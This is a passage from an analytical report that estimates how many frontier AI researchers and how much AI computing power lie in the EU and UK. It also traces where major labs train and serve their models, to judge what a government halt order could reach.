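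Meta's London researchers helped to build agents that enter machine-learning competitions, which is closer to automated AI research. Each agent writes a program that trains a small model, runs the program, checks the score and chooses which earlier version to change next. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a similar loop, but applies it to one piece of code instead of the whole job of training a model. The models Meta's agents train are tiny by frontier standards, so the work shows more about how to organise such agents than about what they could do for Meta's largest training runs.

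In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including jobs in the older research laboratories but not in the new group that builds its most capable models. The next month Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and the founder of its AI research, announced that he was leaving.

The group that Meta spared works mainly in Menlo Park, California, under Alexandr Wang, and builds the Muse models. Muse Wonder Full scores 50 on the Artificial Analysis index, well above any Mistral model. An order served on Meta's Paris office would probably not delay the next Muse model by much. Some of Meta's researchers in Paris and London may contribute to it, but without headcounts for either city after the cuts, any number is a guess. Allowances of 5 to 80 frontier researchers in Paris and 5 to 40 in London seem wide enough. The London figure belongs in the UK count and would raise the working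 total there from about 795 to 810.

### AMI Labs

LeCun's new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), has its headquarters in Paris. It raised about $1 billion in early 2026 to pursue a line of research he had long argued for at Meta. He thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, because predicting text teaches a system too little about how the physical world behaves.

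AMI wants to build "world models" instead. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text. The systems LeCun favours take in, for example, a few seconds of video and compress it into a short summary of what matters, such as where a cup is and which way it is moving. They then predict the summary of the next few seconds rather than every pixel. A robot with such a model could predict the results of several possible movements and pick the one expected to bring it closest to its goal.

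Whether AMI belongs in the count depends on the wording of the order, as it does for Ineffable Intelligence in London. The count includes AMI for consistency, with the same allowance of 5 to 40 people.

### Offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have offices in several EU cities, but OpenAI and Anthropic mostly use theirs to sell software and deal with European law. This is clearest in Dublin, where American technology companies tend to put their privacy lawyers because, under the EU's data protection rules, a company with its main European establishment in Ireland deals chiefly with the Irish regulator.

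Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Seek More Office Space to Expand in Europe* (2025) reported that Anthropic was looking for around 25,000 square feet in Dublin and that OpenAI wanted a similar amount. At 100 to 150 square feet a person, a common rule of thumb, each office would hold about 170 to 250 people, as many as either company had in London last April. But the size of the offices doesn't show that Dublin is an equal centre of research, because the report connects the expansion to the companies' competition for users, which is a job for sales and support staff.

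The companies' own descriptions also support this. When Anthropic announced over 100 new jobs in Dublin and London in 2025, the only European office it called "research-focused" was in Zurich, outside the EU. OpenAI's largest research group outside the United States is in London and had about 30 people in February, so no single EU office can have had more. A range of 0 to 30 frontier researchers in the EU for each company, with 10 as the working figure, is probably generous.

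Google, by contrast, has done AI research in Paris for years. When it opened an AI centre there in 2024, it said the centre would house 300 researchers and engineers from across the company, including the teams behind YouTube and the Chrome browser. If a quarter to a half of them work for DeepMind, and half to three quarters of those work on frontier models (the same share as in London), Google has about 40 to 115 frontier researchers in Paris. The midpoints of the two shares give 70. The DeepMind share is a guess, and changing it would affect the EU total more than anything known about OpenAI or Anthropic.

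### The Zurich mistake

The research teams in Zurich are the easiest to count by mistake, because they are in Europe but not in the EU. Since Switzerland is also outside the UK, neither an EU measure nor a British one would bind them at work. Google has one of its largest engineering offices outside the United States in Zurich, and DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft have all had AI researchers in the city. Many of these researchers previously worked at Google, and others came from ETH Zurich, the local technical university.

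Even good data can lead to counting researchers and models from outside the EU as if they were inside it. Zeki's regional hiring figures, for example, count a researcher in Zurich the same as one in Paris. Job advertisements for "Europe" and lists of European models have the same problem. Artificial Analysis includes Apertus, an open model from Swiss universities, which an EU order couldn't reach.

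Team members also change employers quickly. OpenAI opened its Zurich office in December 2024 with three researchers it had hired from DeepMind, and within seven months all three had joined Meta. Anyone adding up press reports from that period could have counted the same three people once for each laboratory, and wrongly included them in the EU total each time, although Zurich is in Switzerland.

If the Zurich teams had 100 frontier researchers between them, mistakenly including them would raise the EU's working figure by more than a quarter. To halt their work, another European government would have to ask the Swiss government to issue its own order. However, an employee of a Zurich laboratory is inside the EU on days when they work from home in Konstanz, just over the German border.

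### Smaller developers and Hugging Face

Few other companies in the EU train general-purpose models from scratch. Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, was once Germany's hope for a rival to OpenAI, but in 2024 it turned to helping customers use AI, including models made by others. In Paris, H Company trains agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, and Poolside, an American company with a French office, trains models that write code. The coding models matter most here because writing code is a large part of AI research. Multiverse Computing, in Spain, is not counted because it makes its HyperNova models by compressing models that other developers have trained, although they appear on lists beside other companies' models.

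Hugging Face runs the website where much of the world shares AI models and data, and it also trains small language models of its own. Its founders are French and it has a large team in Paris. In September 2026 The Next Web reported that Nvidia had confirmed it was buying the company for $12.93 billion. A French order would reach the Paris engineers as easily after the sale as before it, but Nvidia's managers in California could then move a halted project to Nvidia staff elsewhere, who would have plenty of chips. A count of researchers doesn't capture this change, which DeepMind also went through when Google bought it in 2014.

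Together these companies get an allowance of 10 to 80 people, which is little better than a guess.

### The range

These estimates use the same rule as the UK count.

| Developer | Who directs the work | Frontier researchers in the EU: low | Working figure | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Paris | 75 | 200 | 390 |
| Google DeepMind | Mountain View, with many senior staff in London | 40 | 70 | 115 |
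| Meta | California | 5 | 25 | 80 |
| AMI Labs | Paris | 5 | 20 | 40 |
| OpenAI | San Francisco | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Anthropic | San Francisco | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Smaller developers and Hugging Face | various | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| **Total** | | **135** | **365** | **765** |

The working figure of 365 researchers for the EU is a little under half the UK's. If "frontier" is read strictly to include only the four American companies, whose models are at or near the top of the index, the EU has about 115 frontier researchers (range 45 to 255), or roughly one for every seven in the UK.

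The EU and Britain also differ in where their research is directed from. Mistral and AMI Labs, both run by their founders from Paris, have about 60 per cent of the EU's researchers on the working figures. In Britain, the two start-ups with leaders in London have about 4 per cent of the researchers, and nearly all the rest work for companies with headquarters in the United States. An EU order would therefore reach most of the people in charge of the work it halted, but most of that work is on models well behind the frontier. A British order would halt work on the leading models, but the American parent companies could reassign much of it.

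## Measuring the AI computing power in the EU and the UK

The EU and the UK together have about 4 per cent of the world's AI computing power, or roughly 800,000 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100, an Nvidia AI chip from 2022. The true share could be between 2 and 6 per cent, because most companies don't publish how many chips they keep in each country.

Europe's AI computing power can be estimated top-down, by multiplying the world's total capacity by Europe's share, or bottom-up, by listing data centres and adding up their capacity. The top-down estimate includes unannounced sites, but the share is hard to check. Anyone can check the bottom-up estimate site by site, but it leaves out whatever companies don't disclose. The two methods are not fully independent, because the published shares mostly come from lists of sites.

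### From megawatts to chips

Some announcements give a site's size in megawatts of electricity, some in chips and some only in euros, so they have to be converted before they can be compared. Mistral's data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris, is a good example because its size is public in both chips and megawatts. Linklaters, the law firm that advised the banks financing it, gives 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips, and The Decoder's *Mistral AI borrows 830 million dollars to operate a new data center* gives the same number and 44 megawatts.

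Dividing 44,000 kilowatts by 13,800 chips gives 3.2 kilowatts per chip. Based on the entries in Epoch AI's dataset of computing clusters, each GB300 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, as is the slightly older GB200. The site therefore has about 34,500 H100-equivalents (13,800 × 2.5), or about 780 per megawatt.

A GB300 on its own needs about 1.4 kilowatts. Nvidia sells the chips in racks of 72, and a full rack, with its ordinary processors and network equipment, draws around 140 kilowatts. Mistral needs 192 racks, which would draw 27 megawatts in total. The published figure of 44 megawatts therefore seems to be for the whole site rather than the chips and servers alone, though the announcements don't specify this. The other 17 megawatts presumably cover cooling, storage, electrical losses and some spare capacity. Epoch AI's estimates allow 3.5 kilowatts per GB300, which would give 48 megawatts,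 within 10 per cent of the published figure.

The conversion to H100-equivalents can also introduce errors, because a chip's measured speed depends on the type of number it is processing. AI chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. Epoch AI's notes mention sources that put the GB300 at 1.5 times the speed of the GB200. That ratio is correct for the very short numbers mostly used to run finished models, but not for those used to train them. Applying it to Mistral's site would give about 52,000 H100-equivalents instead of 34,500.

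The ratio also changes with each generation of chips. xAI's Colossus, in Memphis, was the world's most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, with 200,000 H100s and similar chips on about 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. SWI Compute (2026) announced plans for a British site with nearly 7,000 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips on 30 megawatts, or 4.3 kilowatts per chip. Mistral's ratio would give 9,400 chips for that much power. Newer chips use more power each but do more work per kilowatt, so a conversion that suits a site opening this year will not be accurate for one due in 2031.

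Announced chip counts are sometimes implausible or ambiguous. Sesterce, a French cloud company, said it would put 500,000 GPUs on 600 megawatts in eastern France. That is 1.2 kilowatts per GPU, less than a GB300 draws even without cooling. Epoch AI assumed that the power figure was right and reduced the chip count to 300,000. This seems the better choice, because a site can't run more chips than its grid connection can supply. For another French project, with "close to 500,000" chips, Epoch AI notes that the number could mean single GPUs or packages of two, so the total could be twice as high.

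### Europe's share, from the top

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives the most careful country figures. It covers about 500 systems, identified from company announcements, news reports and existing lists. When it first ran, each had at least 1 per cent of the computing speed of the world's leading system, a threshold that had reached around 2,000 H100s by March 2025. These systems amounted to 850,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the EU.

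Epoch AI maintained the dataset and published country shares from it for May 2025. The United States had about three-quarters and China had 15 per cent, while France, Germany and Japan played what Epoch AI called "marginal roles".

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), part of a scenario about Europe's future with AI, measures computing capacity by electrical power instead of computing speed. It puts Europe's share of the world total at roughly 5 per cent, down from the 6 to 7 per cent that it says analysts reported for early 2025. A draft also quoted a much lower figure from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario. For 2026, the group assumed that the United States would have 87 per cent and China 11 per cent, leaving 2 per cent for everyone else. The published version omits this passage.

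| Estimate | Date | Area | What it measures | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues | March 2025 | EU | computing speed, from a sample of 10–20% of world capacity | 4.6% (calculated) |
| Analysts cited by Europe 2031 | early 2025 | "Europe" | probably the same sample | 6–7% |
| Epoch AI | May 2025 | everywhere outside the US and China | computing speed, the same sample | about 10% |
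| Europe 2031 | June 2026 | Europe with the UK and Norway | power of AI sites of 10 MW or more | about 5% |
| AI Futures Project | 2026 | everywhere outside the US and China | a model's assumption | about 2% |

Pilz and colleagues don't give an EU percentage, but their figures are enough to calculate one. They also report computing speed in operations per second, and by that measure the EU has about 6 per cent as much as the United States. If the United States has 75 per cent of the world's total, the EU has 4.6 per cent. Europe 2031 cites the same paper for its figure of 6 to 7 per cent, so the extra two points or so probably come from the UK, Norway and other countries outside the EU.

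The sample behind all the 2025 figures covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. If coverage were the same everywhere, the EU would have had 250,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents in March 2025, rather than the 50,000 in the sample. But coverage was uneven. Governments publish far more about their supercomputers than companies do, and Europe's share of public machines is unusually large, which would make Europe look bigger than it was. The sample would also miss American cloud companies' chips in Dublin or Frankfurt, which would make Europe look smaller. Pilz and colleagues compared the country shares with other data and think they are sound despite the uneven coverage.

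Epoch AI has also marked the dataset as deprecated and sends readers to a newer database of individual large data centres. It had already warned that country shares could change dramatically. An article that gives the current American share as 75 per cent is probably repeating a figure more than a year and a half old.

The AI Futures Project's figure of 2 per cent can't be right as a measure of where the machines are. The world had about 30 gigawatts (30,000 megawatts) of AI data centres at the start of 2026, and 2 per cent of that is 600 megawatts for Europe, Japan, India, the Gulf states and everywhere else. Europe 2031 attributes the gap to the forecast placing all Western AI computing power in the United States. That simplification matters little in a scenario about a race between America and China, but it makes the figure useless for estimating what an order that depends on location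 could reach.

Europe 2031 gives the best recent estimate of Europe's share of the world's AI computing power, 5 per cent, though its own figures don't quite support that share for today. Five per cent of a world total of 30 gigawatts is 1.5 gigawatts, which fits the start of 2026. The forecast for Europe at the end of the year is about 2 gigawatts. The world total has been growing about 2.2-fold a year, and at that rate it would reach 66 gigawatts by then, reducing Europe's share to 3 per cent.

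Two further corrections partly offset each other. Europe 2031 leaves out general cloud data centres that also hold some AI chips. It expects these to add little, which seems optimistic, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon all rent AI chips to European customers from such places. Its total also includes Norway, which makes it too high for the EU and the UK alone. If Norway has 10 to 30 per cent of European capacity, removing it reduces the 5 per cent to between 3.5 and 4.5 per cent, so the working figure is 4 per cent. The low end of the range, 2 per cent, is the end-of-year 3 per cent with the larger Norwegian share removed. The high end, 6 per cent, is the early-2025 figure with the smaller share removed.

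Converting shares to chips requires a world total, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put at about 20 million H100-equivalents in May. Four per cent of that is 800,000, and the range is 400,000 to 1.2 million. The total also fits the 30 gigawatts reasonably well, since 30 gigawatts divided by 20 million is 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, close to the 1.3 at Mistral's site.

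Mixing power and computing speed in this way introduces a small error. Chinese chips do less work per kilowatt, so China has about 11.5 per cent of the world's AI computing power measured in gigawatts but only 5 per cent in H100-equivalents. Everyone else's share is therefore higher when measured by speed. Europe's would rise from 5 per cent to about 5.4 per cent, a difference well within the uncertainty.

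### The working sites, from the bottom

The table lists the main sites in the EU and the UK where AI chips are running or very probably are. The H100-equivalents are estimates based on the conversions above. JUPITER and Isambard-AI use Nvidia's GH200 chips, each of which counts as one H100-equivalent.

| Site | Owner | AI chips | Power | H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's first deployment | Mistral | 18,000 GB200 | about 43 MW (estimate) | 45,000 | running |
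| Bruyères-le-Châtel, France | Mistral | 13,800 GB300 | 44 MW | 34,500 | probably running |
| Mäntsälä, Finland | Nebius | not published | up to 75 MW | up to 50,000 | running, extent of expansion unclear |
| JUPITER, Jülich, Germany | European and German public bodies | about 24,000 GH200 | about 16 MW | 24,000 | running |
| Copenhagen, Denmark | CoreWeave | Blackwell chips, number not published | 22.5 MW, servers only | about 18,000 when full | mostly running |
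| Isambard-AI, Bristol, UK | University of Bristol, with government money | 5,448 GH200 | about 5 MW | 5,400 | running |
| Google's sites in Finland, Belgium, the Netherlands, Ireland, Denmark and the UK | Google | not published | AI share not published | unknown | running |
| Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud regions | Microsoft, Amazon | not published | AI share not published | unknown | running |

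Mistral's entries are the least certain of those with numbers. In May, W.Media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026) described Bruyères-le-Châtel as an existing 40-megawatt training site. In June, Nvidia wrote that Mistral "is building" the 44-megawatt data centre there, while a separate first deployment of 18,000 GB200 systems was already operational. The timeline in Mistral AI's *The frontier AI cloud* puts the arrival of GB200 racks in July 2025 and GB300 chips in December. The most likely explanation for these differences is that Mistral switched on the GB300 chips in stages.

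The table may also count the same building twice. At Epoch AI's allowance of 2.4 kilowatts per GB200, 18,000 chips need about 43 megawatts, almost exactly the power of Bruyères-le-Châtel. The table lists two deployments because Nvidia describes two, but a site's chip order often changes between the announcement and the opening, so the two numbers could have started as the same plan. Leaving out the GB300 row would lower the total by 34,500.

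The known sites add up to at most about 177,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1 per cent of the world total and 22 per cent of the top-down estimate of 800,000. The sum falls to around 110,000 without the possible double count and with Nebius's Finnish site at its original 25 megawatts.

Most of the gap is probably in the last two rows. Google is the hardest to count because it mainly uses its own chips, TPUs. Pilz and colleagues write that their coverage of TPUs is limited, since Google hardly publicises where it puts them. A Google data centre in Finland may be full of TPUs or may mostly store email and videos, and its electricity use alone won't show which. The gap could also mean that the top-down estimate is too high. If the EU and the UK had only 2 per cent, or 400,000 H100-equivalents, the known sites could be nearly half of that.

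CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, has nine data centres in Europe, according to Asianet Newsable's *CoreWeave Expands AI Cloud Footprint With Denmark Data Center*. The table includes only the one in Copenhagen, because individual figures are lacking for the other eight. Even with those figures, not all eight would belong in the table, because CoreWeave has also announced capacity in Norway, which is outside the EU and the UK.

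Overcounting is just as easy. CNA's *Half of OVHcloud capacity is available, AI model launching in early 2027* reports that the French cloud company OVHcloud has 250 megawatts connected and 140 in operation. Most of OVHcloud's business is ordinary servers for websites and company software, so converting its 140 megawatts at Mistral's ratio would add about 109,000 H100-equivalents that mostly don't exist, and would make it by far the biggest owner in the table.

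The largest American site, xAI's Colossus 2, also in Memphis, had about 946 megawatts in Epoch AI's ranking of September 2026. That is 21 times the power of Bruyères-le-Châtel and nearly 13 times that of Nebius's Finnish site at full size. At 780 to 900 H100-equivalents per megawatt, Colossus 2 has about 740,000 to 850,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the working estimate for the EU and the UK combined.

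### Norway

Many of the AI data centres that people call European are in the Nordic countries, which have cheap hydropower and cold air. Sweden, Finland and Denmark are in the EU, but Norway and Iceland are in neither the EU nor the UK. Europe 2031 reports that most of Europe's AI computing power is in the Nordics today but doesn't give current figures for each country, so the Norwegian share above is an assumption.

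The best-known Norwegian project is "Stargate Norway", near Narvik. OpenAI, the British company Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker announced it in July 2025, with 230 megawatts and 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. At Mistral's ratio, 230 megawatts would be about 180,000 H100-equivalents. That is as much as all the known sites in the table combined, so mistakenly including Narvik in a count of EU and UK sites could double the total. The announcement gives only a target, not the number of chips running.

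A UK order could bind Nscale's managers in London, but not the chips in Narvik.

### Plans that are not yet machines

An emergency order can stop only the machines that exist on the day it takes effect. Europe has far more announced capacity than working capacity, and some of the announced projects have already fallen through.

| Plan | Announced size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Béthune, France (Nebius) | 60 MW at first | first part due December 2026 |
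| Les Ulis, France (Mistral) | 10 MW | due in the third quarter of 2026, opening not confirmed |
| Mistral's sites across Europe | 200 MW by end of 2027, up to 1 GW by 2030 | mostly unbuilt |
| Campus AI, France (Mistral, Nvidia, MGX, Bpifrance) | 1.4 GW | planned before 2030 |
| Three French sites (Sesterce) | 850 MW | planned for 2028 |
| One-gigawatt campus, France (Fluidstack) | 1 GW | reportedly dropped |
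| Stargate UK (OpenAI, Nscale, Nvidia) | 8,000 chips at first, up to 31,000 later | paused |
| Loughton, UK (Nscale for Microsoft) | about 23,000 GB300 | Microsoft has withdrawn |
| British campus (SWI Compute) | 30 MW at first, 530 MW later | first part due by end of 2027 |
| Up to seven EU gigafactories | about 70,000 to 100,000 chips each | taking bids, no construction |
| Narvik, Norway | 230 MW | outside the territory |

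Béthune is the closest to opening. Nebius, a cloud company based in the Netherlands, is building on the site of an old Bridgestone tyre factory. *Nebius lève encore 250 millions d’euros pour son data center* (Mestayer, 2026) reports that the first 60 megawatts are due in December and that the whole project will cost €8 billion. At Mistral's ratio, those 60 megawatts would add about 47,000 H100-equivalents, more than Bruyères-le-Châtel.

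Mistral has the most ambitious plans of any European developer. *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (Mistral AI, 2026) sets out its plan to build up to 1 gigawatt by 2030, more than ten times what it runs now, even if both its current deployments are counted. Mistral is paying for this partly by selling capacity in advance. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ASML, Capgemini and three other anchor customers are committing money now for access to future data centres, for around five years and with no early exit. These commitments are weaker evidence of demand than they look, because ASML is also one of Mistral's investors and another customer, Caisse des Dépôts, belongs to the French state.

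Mistral is also preparing a site in Sweden. IO+'s *Why Mistral's $830M raise is a win for European autonomy* (2026) puts the investment at €1.2 billion and lists the 1.4-gigawatt French campus as a separate project with the Emirati fund MGX and Nvidia. It isn't clear how much of that campus Mistral counts towards its own 1 gigawatt, so adding the two figures could count some capacity twice.

Lists of AI data centres can include planned projects that are later abandoned, and Fluidstack's campus in France is probably an example. Epoch AI's old dataset has it as a "likely" one-gigawatt project for 2028, with Mistral as a user. President Macron had promoted Fluidstack's €10 billion commitment at the Paris AI summit in 2025. A year later, FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL mobilise 705 millions d’euros pour son data center* reported that Fluidstack had apparently withdrawn as Mistral's partner at Bruyères-le-Châtel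 and was concentrating on the American market. A planned data centre at Bosquel, in northern France, had apparently been abandoned too, and this was probably the gigawatt campus. A partner's withdrawal doesn't always end a project, though, since Bruyères-le-Châtel went ahead without Fluidstack.

Britain has lost more of its planned computing capacity than France has. Stargate UK was to start with 8,000 chips and grow to 31,000, but OpenAI has paused it. At Loughton in Essex, Nscale was to install about 23,000 GB300 chips for Microsoft, equivalent to about 58,000 H100s and over ten times the capacity of Isambard-AI. Nscale may still find another customer for the site. Neither project is part of Britain's working capacity yet, and the figures for both come from 2025 announcements.

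### The EU's gigafactories

The EU's largest public plan is for up to seven "AI gigafactories", data centres that governments would help pay for and that companies, universities and public bodies could use. The European Commission opened bidding on 30 July 2026. The plan totals €30 billion, of which €10 billion is to be European and national public money, and the rest has to come from private investors. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, noted that only about €1 billion of the €30 billion was committed.

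The planned gigafactories have become smaller. The Commission's plan of April 2025 called for more than 100,000 processors per site. According to Il Riformista's *Il massimo di sovranità che l’Europa può permettersi sull’IA*, the tender replaces that number with three to four times as many processors as the most powerful existing "AI factory", the EU's name for its current public AI centres. If that means JUPITER, each gigafactory would have 72,000 to 96,000 chips, and seven would have about 500,000 to 670,000. At the 4.3 kilowatts per chip of SWI Compute's planned site, the seven would need 2.2 to 2.9 gigawatts, which is more than all of Europe's AI data centres use today.

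The original deadline for bids was 12 November. Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita* reports that the Commission moved it first to 3 December and then to 4 February 2027. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* gives a deadline of 30 December for the part of the tender that includes Spain's bid, with decisions expected in early 2027. The February and 30 December deadlines may apply to different parts of the tender or reflect successive delays. With either deadline, the first sites would open in 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, since winners have 18 months from signing to start operating.

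Construction had not begun nearly two years after the Commission's president announced the plan in February 2025, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*. Three participants in the bidding described growing doubt about the business model, mainly because few European companies want to rent chips to train their own models. Only €1 billion of the €5 billion promised from the EU budget is available now, and the rest depends on a 2028 to 2034 budget that politicians haven't agreed on. The money already secured covers only the first phase. The second phase, meant to multiply each site's capacity by 2.5 to 3, may never be built, so the full 2.2 to 2.9 gigawatts should be treated as an upper limit.

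### Europe's share in 2031

Europe 2031 estimates that Europe would have almost 21 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2031 if developers carried out nearly all their announced plans. That is ten times as much as at the end of 2026. But it also forecasts that the world total will grow to about 373 gigawatts, so Europe's share would be 5.6 per cent, barely higher than the share it estimates for today. Norway would have 9 per cent of the European total, leaving the EU and the UK with about 19 gigawatts, or 5.1 per cent of the world total.

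The 19 gigawatts depend heavily on a few projects. AI World's *Where is European AI compute heading?* (2026) counts 101 publicly known AI projects in Europe and finds that the ten largest make up more than half of the planned capacity. If those ten failed and everything else went ahead, Europe's share in 2031 would be below 3 per cent, even with Norway included. AI World also notes that the forecast may count a planned Dutch site twice, because the site could turn out to be one of the EU's gigafactories.

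France accounts for much of the uncertainty. The published Europe 2031 forecast gives France 37 per cent of the European total in 2031, or nearly 8 gigawatts. The draft gave it 24 per cent of about 17 gigawatts, or about 4 gigawatts. A week after the forecast came out, AI World gave France 2.4 gigawatts, or 35.3 per cent of the continent's capacity, which implies a European total of 6.8 gigawatts. AI World's figures can't come from the same projection, and it doesn't explain the difference. If the 6.8 gigawatt total were correct, Europe would have less than 2 per cent of the world's capacity in 2031.

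Europe 2031 also describes a second scenario, in which European governments make computing power a priority and the share is higher, at 15 per cent. Chip factories already produce almost as much as they can, so most of the extra capacity would otherwise have gone to the United States. Most of the new data centres would open only in 2030 or 2031, since large ones take years to build.

In the default forecast, Europe's share peaks earlier, at 8 per cent in 2028. Subtracting a tenth for Norway leaves about 7 per cent of the world's AI computing power that an order issued that year could reach, nearly twice today's share. This depends on projects that should already be under construction, but nobody has started building the gigafactories yet.

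## Tracing which research runs on which machines

On the working figures, the EU and the UK have about 1,175 frontier researchers and 800,000 H100-equivalents, but those researchers may not be the ones using those chips. Many of the machines can be used remotely, so Pilz and colleagues warn with their country figures that "AI supercomputer location does not necessarily determine who uses the computational resources".

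The mismatch must be large. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were using about 4.5 million H100-equivalents between them in December 2025. Even if these three used half of all the AI chips in the EU and the UK, about nine-tenths of their compute would be elsewhere. Half would be more than their share worldwide, since Epoch AI thinks the five leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute.

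### How to trace the work

1. Find the laboratory's compute contracts. Good places to look are press releases, stock-market filings and law firms' announcements of their own deals.
2. Find the sites. A contract announcement usually gives a supplier and a sum of money, not a building, and the supplier's nationality is a poor guide to where the chips are.
3. Separate four uses: training the final model, research experiments, research agents, and serving customers.
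4. Mark what is still unknown, and how certain the rest is.

Epoch AI's entries on individual data centres are a good example of how to mark uncertainty. *Google New Albany*, which covers a site in Ohio with about 324,000 H100-equivalents, lists Google as the owner of the chips and DeepMind as the user, but marks the user as "speculative". *Google Omaha* does the same for a site in Nebraska.

The hardest part is distinguishing between training, experiments and serving customers. A final training run needs thousands of closely connected chips for weeks, so only a few sites can host one. Experiments are mostly smaller and can run wherever there is spare capacity. A research agent and the experiments it launches may run in different places. Serving customers is easiest to trace, because customers often want to know where their data goes.

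Knowing where a company trained its best-known model doesn't reveal where it does most of its research. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, not final training runs. At least 66 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, and at most 27 per cent to serving paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. But Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides spending between these uses. The same chip could serve customers in the afternoon and run an experiment at night, so even a complete list of Anthropic's buildings wouldn't show which ones do research.

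### Where Google trains Gemini

Google trained Gemini 2.5 in several data centres at once. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the company's technical report on the model, describes using multiple groups of 8,960 TPUs. Each group works through different training data with its own copy of the model, and all the groups combine their adjustments before starting the next step. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) adds that 93 per cent of the system's potential output was useful progress. Neither paper gives the data centres' locations. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud business, told the trade publication DCD that the company had trained the largest of its first Gemini models at multiple sites, but didn't disclose how many.

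Google probably did not use a European site to train Gemini 2.5. When every group of chips has to wait for the others at each step, long distances waste a lot of time, and Google has much larger known sites in the United States than in Europe. Google has not confirmed this inference.

Newer methods make distance less important. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions. Each site works alone for longer and exchanges adjustments less often, so the sites don't have to wait for one another. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method cut the required connection speed from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84. The model was small by frontier standards, with about 1 per cent of the parameters of Mistral Large 4. But Douillard says the method can use spare chips wherever they are, which would include Finland.

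If Google added a European site to such a run, closing that site would probably not stop the run. In DeepMind's tests, training continued after whole groups of chips dropped out, and those chips rejoined when they became available again.

Gemini runs in the EU to serve customers. Google Cloud's *Gemini serving locations* lists Belgium, Finland, Singapore and four American regions as places that can serve Gemini Code Assist, a tool for programmers. Customers can't choose the location, so a programmer in Ohio could be using chips in Finland without knowing it. The weights of at least one Gemini model must therefore be in the EU whenever the service runs there. It is unknown whether DeepMind's own research agents ever use the same chips.

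### Where Anthropic and OpenAI train their models

Anthropic and OpenAI own very little of the hardware they use, so this section starts with their contracts. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* gives the amounts for six suppliers from a confidential version of Anthropic's prospectus. The table adds three more deals from The Independent's *Anthropic announces $50B investment in new US data centers* (Fluidstack), CNA's *Anthropic to rent AI computing power from Nscale for $45 billion* (Nscale) and International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Strikes $45 Billion Deal With Nscale for AI Computing Power* (Volta).

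| Supplier to Anthropic | Amount | Known location |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leased equipment) | about $161 billion | not given |
| Google | at least $111 billion | not given |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | New Carlisle, Indiana, and possibly others |
| xAI / SpaceX | up to $84.5 billion | Memphis, Tennessee, for at least part |
| Fluidstack | $50 billion | Texas and New York |
| Nscale | $45 billion | West Virginia |
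| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | not given |
| AMD | over $20 billion | not given |
| Volta | $10 billion | Norway |

Most of this money is for future years, so the table is a better guide to where Claude will run than to where it runs now. The four rows without a location add up to about $324 billion, more than 60 per cent of the $518 billion. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all have data centres in the EU and the UK and could supply some of the capacity from there.

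Epoch AI lists New Carlisle, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, as the largest AI data centre by power. It has 818,000 H100-equivalents, about as many as the EU and the UK have combined. Epoch AI counts more, 1.1 million, at Colossus 2 in Memphis. New Carlisle's size and Anthropic's use of it make it a likely place for training Claude, but Epoch AI doesn't match models to sites.

OpenAI's largest known site is in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle runs about a million H100-equivalents. Its size makes it the obvious candidate for training recent GPT models, though that too is an inference. The clearest statement about an older model came from a Microsoft executive, who said GPT-4 was made west of Des Moines, Iowa. Stargate UK would have given OpenAI a named site in Britain, but OpenAI paused the project over energy costs and regulatory concerns, according to IT Pro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate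 project hit the rocks?*.

No European site is publicly known to have been used in training Gemini, Claude or GPT models. This is weak evidence that the training happened elsewhere, because the companies rarely say which American sites they used either. The size of the American sites is better evidence.

### A British landlord in West Virginia

Nscale is a London company, but the machines covered by its contract with Anthropic will be on the Monarch campus in West Virginia. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*, puts the capacity at about 460 megawatts over six years, in the first of three buildings. None of it is available yet, since Kobie (2026), in *Reports*, gives the end of 2027 as the start date. An order to switch off machines in Britain would not affect this contract, either now or in 2028.

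Anthropic's prospectus describes extensive obligations to Nscale, according to Resvoll's October 2026 article *Anthropic letter på sløret om Nscale-avtale*. DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal* reports that another contract of the same size may follow. The location of the machines it covers would have to be traced separately.

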